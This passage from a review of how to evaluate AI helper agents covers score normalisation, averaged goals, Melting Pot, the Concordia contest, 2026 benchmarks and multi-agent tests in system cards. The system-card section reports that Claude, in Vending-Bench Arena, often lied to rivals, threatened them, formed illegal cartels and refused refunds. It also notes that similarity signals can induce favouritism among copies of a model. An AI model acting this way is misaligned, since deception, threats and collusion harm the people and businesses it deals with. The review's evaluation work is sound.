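The score also applies to only one pair of preferences. In each round, the helper divides three units, one each of resources X, Y and Z, between two recipients. One recipient never wants Z and the other never wants X. If each recipient's unwanted resource could be any of the three, there would be nine possible pairs. In three of them, both recipients would reject the same resource, so only two units per round would be useful instead of three. The experiment did not include those pairs, which would be harder to serve.

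The score becomes unreliable when the supervised helper gains little. If success rises only from 50 to 52 per cent, a one-point error in the trained helper's result changes its score by 0.5. A very bad random result can also make scores misleadingly high. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a report on a large suite of multi-agent games, describes this problem with a similar scale, which usually ran from a random agent's result to that of an agent trained directly on the test. In a game called Coins, the random agent lost so many points that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. To take invented figures, if a random agent earns −300, an uncooperative one 0 and the best one 60, the uncooperative agent scores 300/360, or 0.83.

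In one set of cooking tests, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. If the supervised helper does no better than the random agent, a score based on the share of its gain over that agent has no useful meaning. Papers should therefore always report the raw results beside the score.

### When the average leaves out a goal

Suppose a recipient has four possible goals, each equally likely. One is to enter a small room whose door locks once the recipient is inside. A helper trained to keep the recipient's choices open blocks that door. The table gives invented success rates.

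| Goal | Random helper | Supervised helper | Trained helper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the printer | 30% | 70% | 95% | 1.63 |
| Reach the coffee machine | 30% | 70% | 95% | 1.63 |
| Reach the window | 30% | 70% | 90% | 1.50 |
| Enter the room that locks | 30% | 70% | 0% | −0.75 |
| Average | 30% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

On average, the trained helper matches the supervised one exactly, but a recipient whose goal is to enter the small room never gets in. That recipient would do better with a helper that moved at random.

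Results on a rare goal are easier to miss in the average. If only 5 per cent of test episodes involve the small room, a helper that only matches the supervised one on the other goals averages 66.5 per cent and scores 0.91. Testing every goal the same number of times avoids this. The designer can then weight the results by how common each goal is in practice, and report both averages.

The lowest result in a long list is partly bad luck. Suppose a helper succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each of 50 goals, and the designer runs ten episodes per goal. There is about an 81 per cent chance that at least one goal will show five successes or fewer. To correct for this, the designer can pick out the worst goals in one set of episodes and measure them again in a fresh set.

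### Common errors

A recipient that trains alongside its helper may learn a private convention with it, as the red and blue agents did on the green squares. Swapping recipients between runs measures this effect. If success is 90 per cent within the original pairs and 50 per cent after the swap, 40 percentage points depend on familiarity. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that joint training made no difference on their grids, but opening a door or standing aside requires little coordination, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

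Freezing the recipient before the helper trains prevents such conventions, but it also stops the recipient from adapting. A recipient that learned to avoid a corridor because its door was always shut may keep avoiding it after the helper opens the door, so the helper gets no credit for something that would have helped a recipient able to learn. A frozen recipient also can't learn to exploit or depend on the helper. Freezing is best for comparing helpers, because any difference in the results comes from the helpers. Afterwards, the designer should let the recipient learn and test it both with the helper and after the helper has left.

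The dead-end grid showed that the helper's reward can rise while the recipient gets nothing. To catch this, the designer can plot both rewards on the same graph throughout training. Franzmeyer and colleagues did this for the foraging game, and the two rewards rose together. That result covers only the goals tested, so the designer should also plot both rewards for the goals set aside.

Some tasks can reveal interference but not help, because the recipient doesn't need any. On the dead-end grid, the recipient can fetch the apple alone, so a helper that stands still in a corner gets a perfect result. The foraging game leaves plenty of room for help, since the recipient's normalised reward was 4.0 per cent with a random partner and 94.3 per cent with a cooperative one.

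Designers can also adjust a task until help matters. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted clear differences between methods within a day of training, so in the game of tag they cut the recipient's speed and acceleration to 70 per cent of their original values, halved them for two of the three pursuers, and started the helpers near the recipient. These changes are reasonable for comparing methods, but the benefit may be a different size in the ordinary game.

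Copies of one model are a poor substitute for varied partners. When Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model on a shared programming project, 18 of them independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. A test with 30 such partners may be little more varied than a test with a few. Copies may also treat each other unusually well. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) concludes that signals of similarity can induce cooperation, based on games in which agents first learned how closely another agent's benchmark answers matched their own. A helper tested only with its own copies might therefore be less helpful to other models. The partners should include models from several developers, with at least one developer's models held out until the final test.

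### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of how well agents cope with social situations they did not face in training. Researchers can train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like, then place some of them in test scenarios with background agents the group has never met. The first version had more than 80 scenarios, and the 2022 version by Agapiou and colleagues has more than 250, based on over 50 games. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and a minority in others, where they may have to notice and follow the local conventions.

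The protocol is good at separating the effect of unfamiliar partners from that of an unfamiliar environment, because the agents already know the game. But its main score is the tested agents' average reward, which is a poor measure of help. An agent that gained 10 points by taking 30 from the background agents would score higher than one that gave up 1 point to earn them 30. Agapiou and colleagues suggest using the background agents' average reward, and how unequally they share any gain or harm, as secondary measures of whether agents are fit for practical use. A researcher evaluating a helper could make the background agents' average reward the main score and compare it across the four baselines.

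Players' goals are only partly hidden. In many games, every player earns points by the same rules, so an agent can learn from its own reward what its partners are probably trying to do. Goals are better hidden in a game called Allelopathic Harvest. Its sixteen players earn 2 points for eating a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other, and berries ripen faster when more of the field is the same colour. In one scenario, four tested agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green. Each player's colour changes to match the berry it last planted, which gives the others a clue to its preference. However, the tested agents score only for what they eat themselves.

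Agapiou and colleagues also trained some agents on the whole group's average reward. These agents did worse overall than self-interested ones, but they were the only ones to do significantly better than random in Clean Up, a harsh social dilemma. An agent trained on a shared reward has difficulty telling which of its own actions earned the reward, and a supervised helper can have the same difficulty.

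Papers that use Melting Pot do not always measure how agents handle strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, trained and evaluated agents only in the original games, without the test scenarios, and gave every agent the sum of all the rewards. This suited its purpose of studying communication within a team.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents for text-based situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The background characters followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others did. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 that they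 had held back.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score possible in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the scenarios they could see.

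Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the contest compared the code that teams built around the model. The results are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models cooperate. The contest also doesn't measure help for its own sake, because the organisers designed the scenarios so that an agent could achieve its own goal only by finding shared gains. There is no reason to expect a high score from an agent that helped a partner but set back its own goal.

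### Newer benchmarks for language model agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 limit what each agent knows, but most hide evidence rather than goals. In *MASBench* (2026), two agents receive the same question but different private information, which they must combine before answering. Each agent knows its partner's goal because both are trying to answer the same question.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) tests joint decisions by agents that each see only part of the situation. The paper lists as limitations that it has no human baselines and does not test different mixes of partners. It leaves cross-play, in which agents work with partners from other systems, to future work. Its results therefore depend on particular teams and on the one set of tools and prompts it used.

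In *PrefBench* (2026), a language model sells to a simulated buyer whose objectives are hidden. The seller can't see how much the buyer will pay, which features it values, how patient it is or when it will walk away. But the seller aims for its own profit, so learning what the buyer wants may just let it charge more. The simulator already contains the buyer's preferences, so a researcher could turn this into a test of helping by scoring the seller on how well each deal suits the buyer.

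The test of favours that Choudhury and colleagues built is closer to a test of helping, because its agents share no reward.

| Benchmark | What an agent can't see | What its score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot (Agapiou and colleagues) | How its partners behave and, in a few games, their tastes | The tested agents' own reward |
| Concordia (Smith and colleagues) | Its partners' strategies and the test scenarios | Its own goals, reached through shared gains |
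| *MASBench* | Its partner's evidence | The right answer to a shared question |
| *PrefBench* | The buyer's preferences and limits | The seller's profit |

None of these four both hides the other agent's goal from the helper and scores the helper on how well that agent achieves it. The experiments that do, such as those with door grids, simulated households and Minecraft houses, mostly use specially trained helpers in a single kind of environment.

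### Multi-agent tests in system cards

System cards are the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, found almost no multi-agent evaluations in them. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Such a test can reveal harmful behaviour. In Vending-Bench Arena, according to Anderson, Claude often lied to rivals, threatened them, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

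Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how well several copies of the model work on one task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, a team of ten answered 93.6 per cent of questions correctly, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. On a test of rebuilding programs without their source code, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took.

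Every member of these teams could read the full task, so no objective was hidden. In another arrangement, a lead agent created subagents that saw only the lead's instructions, not the original task. This is more like helping a recipient whose goal is unknown, but the lead could tell the subagents what it wanted. The partners were also all copies of one model.

Anderson's list of exceptions is slightly too short. A commentary titled *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a search test from the Opus 4.5 card in which Opus directed other Claude models. The newsletter *mythos 5 just got released* reports a multi-agent BrowseComp score of 93.3 per cent for Mythos 5, whose card (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5) came out in June. Like the main tests for Opus 5, these measure how well Claude models perform as a team, not whether one agent helps another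 whose goal it can't see.

Anderson's count stops in August, so it doesn't cover later cards, such as the one Anthropic published in September for Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer could add a test of helping to the team tests it already runs. The developer would give one agent a private goal, pair it with another developer's agent, which can't see the goal, and compare how often the first agent succeeds with and without the partner.
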